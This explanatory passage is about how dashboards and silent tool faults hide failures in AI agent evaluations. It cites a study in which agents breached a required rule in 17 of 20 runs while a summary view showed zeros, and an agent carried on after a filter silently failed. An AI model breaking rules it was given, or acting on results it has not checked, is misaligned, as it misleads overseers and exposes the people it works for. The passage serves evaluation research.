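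Dashboards can hide a problem even when the underlying record is sound. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that worked from a simulated firm's 415 contacts. One summary view left out a rule the agents were supposed to follow, so a breach that occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as a row of zeros. The tools also had silent faults. When an agent filtered by a nonexistent field, the tool ignored the filter and returned all 415 contacts, and the agent carried on as if the filter had worked. The researchers discarded 51 runs because of such faults, and found the most serious one only by auditing their own test system.

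Companies sometimes publish their own accounts of such failures. When Anthropic investigated the word limit in Claude Code's system prompt, it could see from the release history when the limit was added, but it learned that the limit did harm only by running an ablation.
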